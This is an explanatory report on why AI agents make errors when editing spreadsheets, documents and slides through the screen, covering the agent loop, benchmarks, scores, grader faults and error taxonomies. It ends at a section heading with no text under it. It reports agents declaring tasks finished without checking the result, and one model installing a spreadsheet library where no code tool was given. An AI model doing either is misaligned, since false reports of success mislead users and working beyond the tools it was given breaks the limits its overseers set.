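# Why AI agents make errors when they edit spreadsheets, documents and slides through the screen

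## What does an agent see and do when it edits an Office file through the screen?

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface, the windows, menus and buttons that people use. It receives screenshots or a text description of the screen, and sends back clicks, drags and keystrokes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models with this ability, and one obvious use is editing Excel spreadsheets, Word documents and PowerPoint slides.

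A model can also change such a file without the interface, by running a program that rewrites it. These code tools usually need fewer steps and succeed more often. However, many applications have no public programming interface, as Wang, Li and Chen (2025) note in *From Imperative to Declarative*, and the ones that exist tend to cover only part of what the application can do. In *PPT-EVAL*, a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found that an agent working through code struggled to insert a SmartArt diagram or apply a new design theme, which at least one GUI agent managed. A GUI agent can in principle reach every command that a person can, but, like a person, it has to find each control, click it and check whether anything happened.

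Each of those can go wrong. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on short tasks. The strongest models of December 2026 scored 98%, so they now make errors fairly rarely on such tasks. Errors are more common with weaker models and on longer jobs.

### The loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model operates the computer only through the developer's own program. The program passes the user's request to the model, which replies with an action, such as "take a screenshot" or "left-click at (512, 742)", where the two numbers count pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. The program performs the action and returns the result, and the model picks its next action. This repeats until the model replies in plain text without requesting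 an action, or until the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Google describes the same loop for its own models. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw and did during one task, and most of what researchers know about agents' errors comes from reading trajectories.

The list of possible actions is short. Anthropic's August 2026 version has 17 tools, including a screenshot, a zoom into one region, several kinds of click, a drag, a scroll, typing, key combinations and a wait. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) recorded people doing office work on Linux desktops and sorted the actions into five families. Of the 1,550 actions they kept, 70.8% were clicks, 11.1% drags, 8.7% text entry, 7.2% key commands and 2.1% scrolls.

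The agent sees the screen as a series of screenshots. A dialog may open or a save may fail between two of them, and a screenshot taken too early shows the application before it has reacted. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after each click for this reason. A typing action also doesn't specify where the text should go. The characters go to whatever part of the program has keyboard focus, and the only sign of focus on the screen may be a thin outline or a blinking cursor.

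Models also often send several actions at once, such as a click, some text and then a screenshot. This saves time, but the model has to choose the text before it sees where the click landed. Wang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a person makes three to five mouse adjustments per second while watching the result, whereas one exchange with a model took 10 to 120 seconds or more. Newer models are much faster. Artificial Analysis calculates that GPT-6.1 Sol needs about a minute and a half to generate all its output for a typical office task. But these models still can't see the screen between one screenshot and the next.

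### Screenshots and accessibility trees

A screenshot works with any program and shows roughly what a person would see. The model has to find the right control in the picture and work out its coordinates, a skill that researchers call grounding. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so the developer's program often has to shrink the screenshot first. In an example from Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot. A screenshot of a web page's area also misses some dropdown menus, because they belong to the operating system rather than the page, and the agent then appears to fail at a menu that it cannot see.

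The alternative is the accessibility tree, a text list of an application's controls that exists mainly for screen readers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) prints one entry from such a tree, for an enabled, visible push button named "Upvote" at position (468, 243), measuring 15 by 15 pixels. Much of this is hard or impossible to get from pixels. In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) give the example of a "Send" button. A screenshot can show the word, but usually not whether it belongs to an enabled button or which control will have focus after a click.

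A tree also lets the agent pick an element by name. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, every element in the list has a tag such as "ref_2", and the agent can use the tag to click the element even if the layout shifts by a few pixels. But the tree's quality depends on the application's developers, and Liu and colleagues warn that real trees are often incomplete, out of date or misleading.

Studies differ in which of these they supply. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gave every model a screenshot, a tree and a history of its recent actions. Artificial Analysis supplied only screenshots. Checking what each study supplied helps when comparing results.

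### A small task, step by step

Artificial Analysis illustrates its benchmark with a tiny spreadsheet, Supplies.xlsx. Three items have figures for May and June. The June figures in column C are 130, 52 and 18, the May total of 184 is already there, and the cell for the June total, C5, is empty. The instruction is to fill in C5 and save. Spelled out in full, the job goes like this:

1. The agent takes a screenshot and reads the June figures. If it reads 52 as 62, every later step can go perfectly and the total will still be wrong.
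2. It adds the numbers and settles on putting 200 in C5. It could add up the May column by mistake.
3. It clicks at (210, 237), where C5 lies in the screenshot. A click one row too low selects C6, and Excel gives no warning, because C6 is a perfectly good place for a number.
4. It types 200. If focus is somewhere else, such as a search box, the number ends up there.
5. It presses Enter, which commits the entry. An agent that skips this leaves a draft that looks finished on the screen.
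6. It waits for the save. Excel for the web saves by itself, and the title bar changes from "Saving" to "Saved", so the danger is in stopping between the two.
7. It calls a tool named "finish". Nothing forces it to look at the sheet again first, and so it can report success on work that it never checked.
8. The grader, an ordinary program with no AI model in it, opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. Graders have bugs as well, and one that accepted only a typed number would wrongly fail an agent that had entered a correct formula.

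In Artificial Analysis' own illustration the agent's part takes just three calls: the click, the keys "200, Enter", and "finish".

### Why office programs are hard for this loop

Spreadsheet cells touch each other, so a click that misses one usually lands on another. On an ordinary web form, a click that misses a button usually lands on empty space and does nothing, which is a clue that it missed. Anthropic's manual lists spreadsheets separately among its limitations. It advises fine-grained mouse control to select individual cells and says that complex spreadsheet operations may take several attempts.

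Wang and colleagues count more than 5,000 controls in Microsoft Office, most of them hidden behind tabs, menus and dialogs at any given time. Making the background of every slide blue in PowerPoint takes six clicks: Design, Format Background, Solid fill, Fill Color, Blue, Apply to All. What a control does can also depend on how the agent reached it. Word's colour picker looks the same whether the agent opened it from Font Color, Outline Color or Underline Color, but choosing blue changes a different property in each case.

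In one run from *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent took about 40 steps to build a single slide in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. It typed a colour code into a properties dialog, styled the text through menus, inserted a video through a file dialog and typed the video's position into another dialog. An agent that could run code inside LibreOffice needed only a handful of calls.

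Modes are a less obvious difficulty. The same click or keystroke has different effects depending on the state the program is in, and the state is easy to miss. Microsoft's *Excel status bar options* lists four modes for a cell:

| Mode | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Ready | The general state, with no entry under way |
| Enter | After the user selects a cell and starts typing |
| Edit | After a double-click on a cell, or F2 |
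| Point | After the user starts a formula and clicks on cells to include |

Suppose a cell holds 184 and the agent wants 200. If it clicks once and types, 200 replaces the old value. If it double-clicks first, the cell enters Edit mode, typing adds to the existing digits, and the result may be 184200. In Point mode, clicking another cell writes that cell's address into the formula instead of moving the selection. The status bar distinguishes these situations only by one small word at the bottom left of the window. Similarly, in PowerPoint, clicking the border of a text box selects the box, while clicking inside it places a cursor in the text, so the Delete key removes either the whole box or one character.

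The web versions add another obstacle. A web page normally contains its text in its source code, where software can read it directly. Excel for the web used to work this way, with a grid built from HTML table elements. Jones (2020), in *Excel for the Web*, explained that Microsoft was replacing these elements with a canvas, an area of the page where the program paints pixels, because it made scrolling much faster. An agent that searches the page source for "130" will not find it if the number is painted on a canvas. Anthropic notes that canvas interfaces often have no useful entry in the accessibility tree either, which leaves the agent with screenshots and coordinates.

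### What the screen shows and what the file contains

An Excel file is a ZIP archive of small text files in a format called XML, such as one for the cell contents and another for the styles. The screen shows a rendering of part of this. When C5 displays 200, the file may contain the number 200 or the formula =SUM(C2:C4), and the two look identical in the grid. If someone corrects one of the June figures, the formula updates but the typed number stays at 200. A column can also display rounded values while the file keeps all the decimals. Gandhi and colleagues mention slide animations and transitions, which are in a PowerPoint file's XML but do not appear in pictures of the slides.

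The screen can also briefly show an edit that the stored file does not yet contain. Jones describes how Excel for the web shows the result of an edit in the browser at once and sends the change to Microsoft's server in the background. Pillai and colleagues, who treat a screenshot as a partial view of a larger hidden state, note that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on the screen by a single character in the title bar.

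### How a benchmark task works

A benchmark task consists of an instruction, a starting file and a grader. PPT-Eval, a typical benchmark, has 120 tasks on 12 real slide decks, ranging from centring a title to redrawing a diagram. For each attempt, the software uploads a fresh copy of the deck, opens it in PowerPoint for the web inside an isolated virtual computer, and gives the agent up to 30 steps, with a new screenshot after every action. The grader then scores each attempt only by comparing the original file with the agent's version, so it can score a GUI agent and a code tool in the same way.

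The grader can be a fixed program, a model, a person or a mix of these. Artificial Analysis uses a program that checks the saved file item by item. Kodandaram and colleagues had four people label each attempt as a success, a partial completion or a failure. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) uses a model that investigates for itself. In one example, the model could not load the usual library for Excel files, so it unpacked the file as a ZIP archive and read the values from the XML.

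PPT-Eval mixes program checks with model judgments, and arranges them in a tree of critical and non-critical requirements. Where a task has both, the score is

max{0, c − 0.3 × (1 − n)}

where c is the average score on the critical requirements and n the average on the others. An agent that meets half of each gets 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. An agent that does the core of the task perfectly and gets every secondary point wrong gets 0.7.

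Benchmarks summarize such scores in two ways. The success rate is the share of tasks done completely, and the partial score is the average share of requirements met, sometimes weighted as above. The two can differ widely. An agent that meets nine of ten requirements in every task has a partial score of 90% and a success rate of zero. On PPT-Eval, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a success rate of 45% and an average partial score of 57%. The 98% from Artificial Analysis is a partial score.

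Partial scores reveal more about where an agent goes wrong, but they are harder to assign accurately. Gandhi and colleagues tested their grader on attempts that people had deliberately left at different stages of completion. It recognised 89% of the perfect attempts but put 44% of those with some progress in the correct band, often because it confused "some" with "significant" progress. The success rate is probably the better guide for someone who has to send the finished file to a client, since a person still has to find the error even if only one slide in a deck is wrong.

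## How often do agents fail at office tasks?

In 2024, the best agents failed more than 90% of office tasks that a person could do in a few minutes. By December 2026, the best agents lost about 2% of the points on short tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. The results in between vary a lot, even for the same model, because researchers used different tasks, tools and graders.

### OSWorld, 2024 to 2026

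The longest record comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks on a Linux computer. Many of the tasks come from forums and tutorials, and each task has its own grading script. The office tasks use LibreOffice, whose Calc, Writer and Impress correspond to Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Computer science students who had never seen the tasks or the software completed 72.36% of the whole set, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24% using the accessibility tree. With screenshots alone, no model completed more than 5.80%.

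Agents did worse on office tasks than on most others. GPT-4 completed 26.53% of the tasks in a code editor and an image editor, but only 3.58% of the office tasks. The students completed 71.79% of the office tasks and did about as well in every other category, so office tasks weren't unusually hard for people. The highest office score for any model was 8.55%, which GPT-4V reached when Xie and colleagues drew a numbered box around each control so that the model could name a number instead of working out coordinates. Overall, the boxes helped GPT-4V less than the researchers had hoped. They suspected that the large number of elements on the screen, such as spreadsheet cells, cluttered the picture.

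In July 2025 the team repaired many of the tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, according to XLANG Lab's project page, *OSWorld*. The table gives some of the leading scores since then for single models that had neither an accessibility tree nor a separate tool for running code. The scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

| Date of result | Model | Step limit | Success rate |
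|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

Agents with a code tool did even better. One from the company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% in July 2026. That month, Pillai and colleagues reported that the best agents scored above 85%.

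Some of the rise since 2024 probably comes from higher step limits. Xie and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with that limit, 58.1% with 50 steps and 62.9% with 100, so raising the limit from 15 to 100 cut its failures by about a third. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the students' 72% dates from the original tasks, before the repairs, and they were learning the software as they went.

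### Spreadsheets, documents and slides separately

An overall OSWorld score mixes office work with web browsing, email and video playback. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) breaks down one agent's results by application. In January 2026, this agent completed 16 of 23 Writer tasks (69.6%), 27 of 47 Calc tasks (57.4%) and 20 of 47 Impress tasks (42.6%). Because there are only 23 Writer tasks, each one changes the Writer score by more than four points.

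*SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models in October 2026, running each one three times. The table shows the average scores in percent.

| Model | Calc | Writer | Impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.8 | 84.0 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 78.0 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 60.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.1 | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.2 | 40.6 | 31.9 |

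The gap between strong and weak models is widest on spreadsheets. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, does much worse in Calc than in Writer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro does best in Calc. The difficulty of clicking precisely on small cells may explain some of the gap. Strong models may also avoid clicking cells by writing scripts, which OSWorld permits.

Repeated runs help separate tasks that a model can't do from tasks that it does unreliably. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 83.7% on Calc but completed each of the 47 tasks in at least one of its three runs, so all its failures were on tasks it could do. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.3% on Impress and completed only 70.2% of the slide tasks at least once, failing the other 14 every time.

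The same models did far worse in programs they had never seen. Jin and colleagues used AI agents to write 182 new desktop applications, then built ten test tasks for each of twelve of them, including a word processor, a slide editor and a table editor. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 30% in the word processor, 27% in the slide editor and 40% in the table editor, while GPT-5.5 averaged 33%, 33% and 67%. The comparison is rough, because these tasks also contain decoys and objects that the agent must leave alone, and there are only ten tasks per program. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that familiarity with LibreOffice accounts for part of the OSWorld scores.

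### A test with only the screen

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a stricter test, with 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The test mainly compared GUI agents with agents that work through commands, so it gave both the same starting files, instructions and graders. Most of the tasks came from an earlier benchmark, *OpenComputer* (2026), whose instructions often spelled out the steps. Zhou and colleagues rewrote them to describe only the intended result. They also told the GUI agents not to open a terminal, a scripting console or a macro editor, even by clicking.

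The grader looks only at the final state of the application and its files, so an agent can take any route it likes through the menus. It passes a task only if every check succeeds. These are the pass rates for the six GUI agents, in percent:

| Model | Spreadsheets | Documents | Slides | All 440 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 51.3 | 78.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
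| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 25.6 | 34.4 | 49.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 21.9 | 38.6 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 5.6 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

Judging by the percentages, the benchmark has 36 spreadsheet, 39 document and 32 slide tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are therefore one task apart on spreadsheets and one on documents, which is no real difference. GPT-5.4 is ahead by seven tasks on slides. The four weaker models all did worse on each kind of office work than on the benchmark as a whole.

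Some of these scores are much lower than the same models' scores on OSWorld-Verified. Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% there in April 2026 but passed only one in six spreadsheet tasks here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% there and 49.1% here. The ban on terminals, the shorter instructions and the rule that every check must succeed could each explain part of the difference.

Another possibility is that developers have tuned some models to OSWorld or to very similar tasks. *OpenComputer* reports an even larger gap for two small open models. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B falls from 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified to 5.7% on *OpenComputer*'s tasks, and EvoCUA-8B falls from 46.1% to 10.9%. GPT-5.4 shows no such large drop. It completed 68.3% of the tasks with an average partial score of 88.4%, which implies that its failed attempts still earned about 63% of the marks on average. Most of its failures were partly finished jobs,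 so a user would have to decide whether to repair the file or start again.

### Short tasks in Microsoft Office, December 2026

Artificial Analysis ran its test on Microsoft's own programs and on newer models. In each of the 52 main tasks, the agent gets a short brief and edits Office files stored in a real OneDrive folder, using Excel, Word or PowerPoint for the web. It can look, click, type and move between pages, but it has no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 if the agent has to deliver a second file, and the time limit is two hours. The grading program gives partial credit.

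GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. They lost most of their points on two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, which require the agent to follow a drawn line across the page. These tasks accounted for all of the points Opus lost, more than 90% of those Astra lost, and more than 80% of those Terra and Sol lost. Opus lost 2% of the total on these two tasks, so it must have earned only about half the marks on them. On the other 50 tasks, which involve ordinary editing, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%.

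Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. By contrast, in 2024 Xie and colleagues listed imprecise coordinates among the main causes of failure.

Retries fix only some errors. For Terra, Haiku, GPT-6 Luna and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. The models' speeds differ much more than the leaders' scores do. Artificial Analysis calculates that MiMo takes about an hour to generate its output for a typical task, while Opus takes 7.8 minutes and Astra takes 1.5.

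Artificial Analysis considered three ways to toughen the benchmark: making tasks harder until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts where agents had made mistakes. None of these produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use, and it concluded that browser-based office work is solved.

### Why longer tasks give a different answer

Computer use is far from solved, judging by the results of *OSWorld 2.0*, a successor to OSWorld that appeared in June 2026. The benchmark has 108 tasks, some of them in the office suites LibreOffice and WPS. Pillai and colleagues cite a best result of 20.6% of tasks completed, with a partial score of 54.8%.

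The tasks in the two benchmarks differ greatly in length. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly fifty times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld, and an agent makes about 318 tool calls per task. The main tasks from Artificial Analysis have limits of 108 to 170 turns. The fair comparison is between 98% and 54.8%, since both are partial scores. The OSWorld 2.0 result also comes from models about half a year older.

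So "solved" describes how the strongest models handle a short edit with a clear brief, but not yet how they handle an afternoon's work across several programs. Artificial Analysis has itself built 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of 10 source files and limits of 350 to 900 turns.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

Benchmarks sometimes record a failure when the agent did the job. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every attempt from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

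They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of verdicts, the grader rejected a task the agent had completed. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible or something in its environment had broken. For OSWorld, 10 of 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery data.

These estimates are rough. On the 104 shared cases, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on who was judging. Dong and colleagues also audited only recorded failures, so they did not measure how often a grader passes faulty work.

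If an agent scores 60% and 17.5% of its recorded failures were graded wrongly, its true score is about 67%. For an agent that scores 86%, the same correction adds only 2.5 points. But the share of recorded failures that are graded wrongly probably rises as agents improve, because agents make fewer real errors while the faulty tasks stay in the benchmark.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, examined the OSWorld tasks one by one when the top scores were just under 70%, and found serious errors in about 10% of them. Some errors make a task too hard. For example, one task requires the agent to fill gaps in a table and calculate a price. The grader's answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Errors can also make a task too easy, as when the user asks to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. If one task in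 ten is faulty, a score of 90% rather than 86% is weak evidence that an agent is better.

Task setup can also go wrong. XLANG Lab describes a Writer task in which the agent must insert a picture at the user's cursor. The setup program presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer hasn't finished loading, the cursor isn't in the position required for grading, and the agent can fail because of an error that occurred before it started.

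Many instructions are ambiguous too. In one task the agent has to align the first text box on each of three consecutive slides, using right, center and left alignment in turn. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align" clearly meant the text or the box. On two of the slides the text boxes also belong to a group, which makes "first" unclear. An agent can know how to use Impress and still guess wrong. The ambiguity is realistic, since managers give vague instructions too, but interpreting such instructions is a separate skill from operating the program.

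Scores from different dates are also hard to compare because the tasks keep changing. Since the overhaul of July 2025, the team has edited about 10% of the instructions, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites.

An agent's score also depends on the program around the model. Kimi K2.5 has an official OSWorld-Verified score of 63.3%, but it averaged 44.3% when Jin and colleagues ran it. Qwen3.7-Plus has an official score of 73.3% and averaged 53.1% in their runs. These averages were lower even though Jin and colleagues left out the tasks that span several applications, which are usually the hardest. A gap of a few points between two models from different studies therefore means very little.

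Epoch AI found that almost half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no use of the interface. About 15% need only a terminal, and in another 30% scripts can replace much of the clicking. One spreadsheet task is to fill every blank cell in B1:E30 with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install a Python library for editing spreadsheets in a setup that gave it no code tool. High Calc scores on OSWorld may therefore partly reflect programming skill. Zhou and colleagues told agents not to program, and Artificial Analysis gave the agent only a browser, so their results are better evidence of how well agents read, click and type.

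## What kinds of error do agents make, and how common is each?

The errors that agents make in office programs fall roughly into six kinds:

- Reading error: the agent misreads a value, label or state on the screen. For example, it takes 3,180 for 3,130 and copies the wrong figure into a report.
- Path error: the agent looks for a command in the wrong place, or stops before the dialog that holds it. It might search Word's Insert tab for Track Changes, which is on the Review tab.
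- Pointing error: a click or drag lands on the wrong spot. The agent tries to select only the 2 in "H2O", to make it a subscript, and selects the O as well.
- Entry error: the content or setting that the agent puts in is itself wrong. It writes =SUM(B2:B9) when the figures run down to B10.
- Tracking error: the agent loses a requirement, a source or an earlier context between steps. The user wants a heading blue and centred, and the agent only makes it blue.
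- Checking error: the agent misses the final confirmation, stops at the wrong time, or does not notice that the result is wrong. It reports a presentation as saved while the dialog for replacing the old file is still open.

No single study uses exactly these six kinds of error. They combine several published schemes and match them only loosely, because some schemes sort errors by what went wrong on the screen and others by the cause. *OpenCUA* (2025), the source of the H2O example, has a category for insufficient task knowledge, which includes an agent that edited the blank cells one by one because it did not know Calc's bulk-fill feature. The same lack of knowledge could lead to a path error in one task and an entry error in another.

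The table shows how four schemes correspond to the six kinds of error. One scheme, from *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026), divides failures into four groups.

| Kind | Kodandaram and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | None | None | None | Visual state misunderstanding |
| Path | Hidden paths, learned procedures, some defaults | Navigation and control discovery | Plan loops, hallucinated features | Hidden operation blindness |
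| Pointing | Ungrounded actions | Part of navigation | Grounding | Grounding error |
| Entry | Malformed formulas and other structured requests, some defaults | Part of workflow execution | None | Part of cognitive failure |
| Tracking | Dropped constraints, lost context, cross-application failures | Part of workflow execution | Specification violations, state loss | Part of cognitive failure |
| Checking | Termination, missing final action | Self-checking gap, part of workflow execution | Repetition without effect, premature stop, missed verification | Part of cognitive failure |

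Three of the four schemes have no category for reading errors. If an agent misreads a number, the annotators have to put the failure in another category or leave it out, so these three studies can't show how common misreading is.

### Everyday commands in desktop programs

Kodandaram and colleagues published the most detailed count for office programs in September 2026. For three weeks, eight blind people who use screen readers gave an agent 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications during their normal work on Windows. Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote accounted for 600 of these (48%), and the rest were for programs such as Outlook, File Explorer, Zoom and media players. Most commands were short requests, such as inserting a table or changing a font.

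The participants used GPT-5. The researchers later ran the same commands on four other models, starting each time from a fresh copy of the application. GPT-5 completed the most commands (52.5%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (48.5%), Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (43.9%), UI-TARS (39.8%) and Qwen3-VL (37.9%). The difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). GPT-5's success rate was 59% in PowerPoint, 53% in Word, 44% in Excel and 35% in OneNote.

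Four annotators first did each task themselves to learn which steps it needed. They then reviewed every attempt and noted all the types of failure that applied. Their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is high for this kind of labelling.

| Category | What the agent did | Base | GPT-5 | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded action | Named a control that wasn't there, or gave coordinates that missed it | Unsuccessful | 24.6% | 22.6% |
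| Hidden path | Did not find a command behind another menu or dialog | Unsuccessful | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| Learned procedure | Followed familiar steps that did not fit the program | Unsuccessful | 17.1% | 9.6% |
| Lost context | Forgot an earlier state, such as which sheet had been open | Unsuccessful | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Default | Chose a common option instead of the requested one | Unsuccessful | 11.4% | 6.5% |
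| Cross-application | Did only one side of a job in two programs | Unsuccessful | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Structured request | Got a formula, range or order wrong | Unsuccessful | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Dropped constraint | Met some of the user's requirements and lost others | Partial | 20.6% | 22.4% |
| Termination | Stopped too early, or kept going to no effect | Partial | 17.6% | 19.1% |

The shares do not add up to 100% because one attempt can have several labels and the percentages are not all based on the same total. The five models made 3,489 unsuccessful attempts. Of these, 2,148 were partial completions, in which the agent did at least one necessary step, and the last two rows count only those. Dropped constraints affected at least 13.8% of all unsuccessful attempts, and termination errors at least 11.8%. These figures are minimums because the complete failures could include more of both.

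No kind of error dominates. Hidden paths and learned procedures, both path errors, received 1,057 labels in total. The three tracking categories received 994, and ungrounded actions received 789. There were probably fewer than 789 pointing errors in the strict sense, because ungrounded actions include cases where the agent looked for a real button on the wrong tab. The researchers also describe agents that chose the right export format and never clicked Save, but they give no count for such missing final actions.

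The low figure for entry errors, 5.7%, is a poor guide to how often agents get a formula wrong when they have to write one. Only 17% of the commands were spreadsheet operations, and many of those involved no formula, so agents had few chances to make an entry error.

The sample is also biased because some participants stopped trying certain kinds of task after the agent failed at them repeatedly. For example, some avoided advanced formatting in OneNote after having trouble with it in Word. The counts probably understate errors in those kinds of task.

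### Two other counts

Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 on their screen-only tasks and gave each a single main label. They attributed 61.3% to workflow execution, which covers doing operations in the wrong order, missing a confirmation and stopping too early. The other 38.7% were navigation failures, in which the agent did not find the right menu, tab or setting.

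These figures have no separate share for checking errors because of how Zhou and colleagues labelled the failures. They describe a third type, in which the agent declares success without checking that the saved or exported file exists, but they counted each of these cases under the navigation or workflow failure that occurred with it. They call the proportions a coarse summary, since an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the workflow, or fail to finish the workflow because it never finds the menu. The sample also comes from all 18 applications in their benchmark, and only about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks involve spreadsheets, documents or slides.

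Dong and colleagues, whose July 2026 audit found many wrongly graded attempts, also diagnosed the 122 failures that they judged to be the agent's own. Their scheme has three tiers:

- Verification and feedback accounted for 48 failures (39.3%). In 36 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, in 8 it stopped too early, and in 4 it missed a check or got one wrong.
- Planning accounted for 43 (35.2%). These were 20 loops in which the agent found no workable alternative, 18 violations of the instructions, and 5 plans that relied on a feature that did not exist.
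- Execution accounted for 17 (13.9%), made up of 9 grounding errors, 6 faulty tool calls and 2 cases of lost context.

Another 6 failures fit none of the tiers, and 8 were too ambiguous to classify. In a typical case of repetition, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

The difference between 48 and 43 is too small to rank checking above planning, especially since the two AI judges agreed only moderately on the diagnoses, with a score of 0.41. But both tiers are more than twice the size of the execution tier, and a modest number of disputed labels would not reverse that. A greater limitation for this report is that 75 of the 122 failures come from websites, and the 47 from OSWorld include tasks outside the office programs.

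### Why the counts disagree

Suppose an agent has to put a total in cell C5 but clicks C6, types the number there and reports that it has finished without looking at the sheet again. Dong and colleagues label the earliest error that makes the attempt fail, so they would probably call this a grounding error. Kodandaram and colleagues apply every label that fits, so the same attempt could count as both an ungrounded action and a termination error. In a study that started from the agent's final message, it would count as a checking error.

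Every error category can look common when a failure can have more than one label. When Choi and colleagues labelled the failures of GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, the shares of their four categories added up to about 250%, an average of two and a half labels per failed task. *Plover* (2026), which studies how users can steer an agent through its plan, counts a font-formatting task in LibreOffice Writer as both a planning error and a grounding error. With only one label per task, one of these errors would not have been counted.

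The first error is also hard to find. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark where each root cause became recognisable in 300 failed OSWorld attempts. Some errors became recognisable only several steps after the agent made them, so an annotator who reads forward until something looks wrong will tend to blame a later step than one who works back from the end.

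Some errors are hard to classify even with a careful rule. Dong and colleagues treat repetition as a planning error if the agent can't think of an alternative, and as a checking error if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that an action did nothing. The second group could include an agent that clicks just beside a button and then clicks the same spot again. Its first error is the misplaced click, but the attempt fails because the agent repeatedly doesn't notice the miss.

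The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Choi and colleagues ran the same model on OSWorld and on WebForge, a set of web tasks, and used the same error labels for both. Grounding (pointing) errors were the least common of the four types on OSWorld, where they appeared in 27.5% of failures, but were among the most common on WebForge, at 70.0%. Errors with hidden operations fell from 67.1% of failures on OSWorld to 8.0% on WebForge. The researchers attribute these differences to the small, crowded click targets on web pages and the many commands that desktop programs keep in menus.

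The input an agent receives also affects which errors it makes. Agents in Kodandaram's study received the accessibility tree, which should prevent some reading and pointing errors. Artificial Analysis supplied only screenshots and found that reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models it audited. However, it counted lost points, so one misread chart that spoils ten cells counts for more than a single wrong font. The other studies counted failed attempts.

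Longer tasks give an agent more chances to lose track of a requirement or do steps in the wrong order. This may be one reason Zhou and colleagues found so many workflow failures. Their tasks took GPT-5.4 an average of seven and a half minutes, while many of Kodandaram's commands needed only a few clicks.

The studies also cover different models, and a figure pooled across models gives more weight to the weaker ones because they fail more often. In Kodandaram's study, Qwen3-VL accounted for 781 of the 3,489 unsuccessful attempts and GPT-5 for 597.

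### Do errors shift from pointing to reading and checking as models improve?

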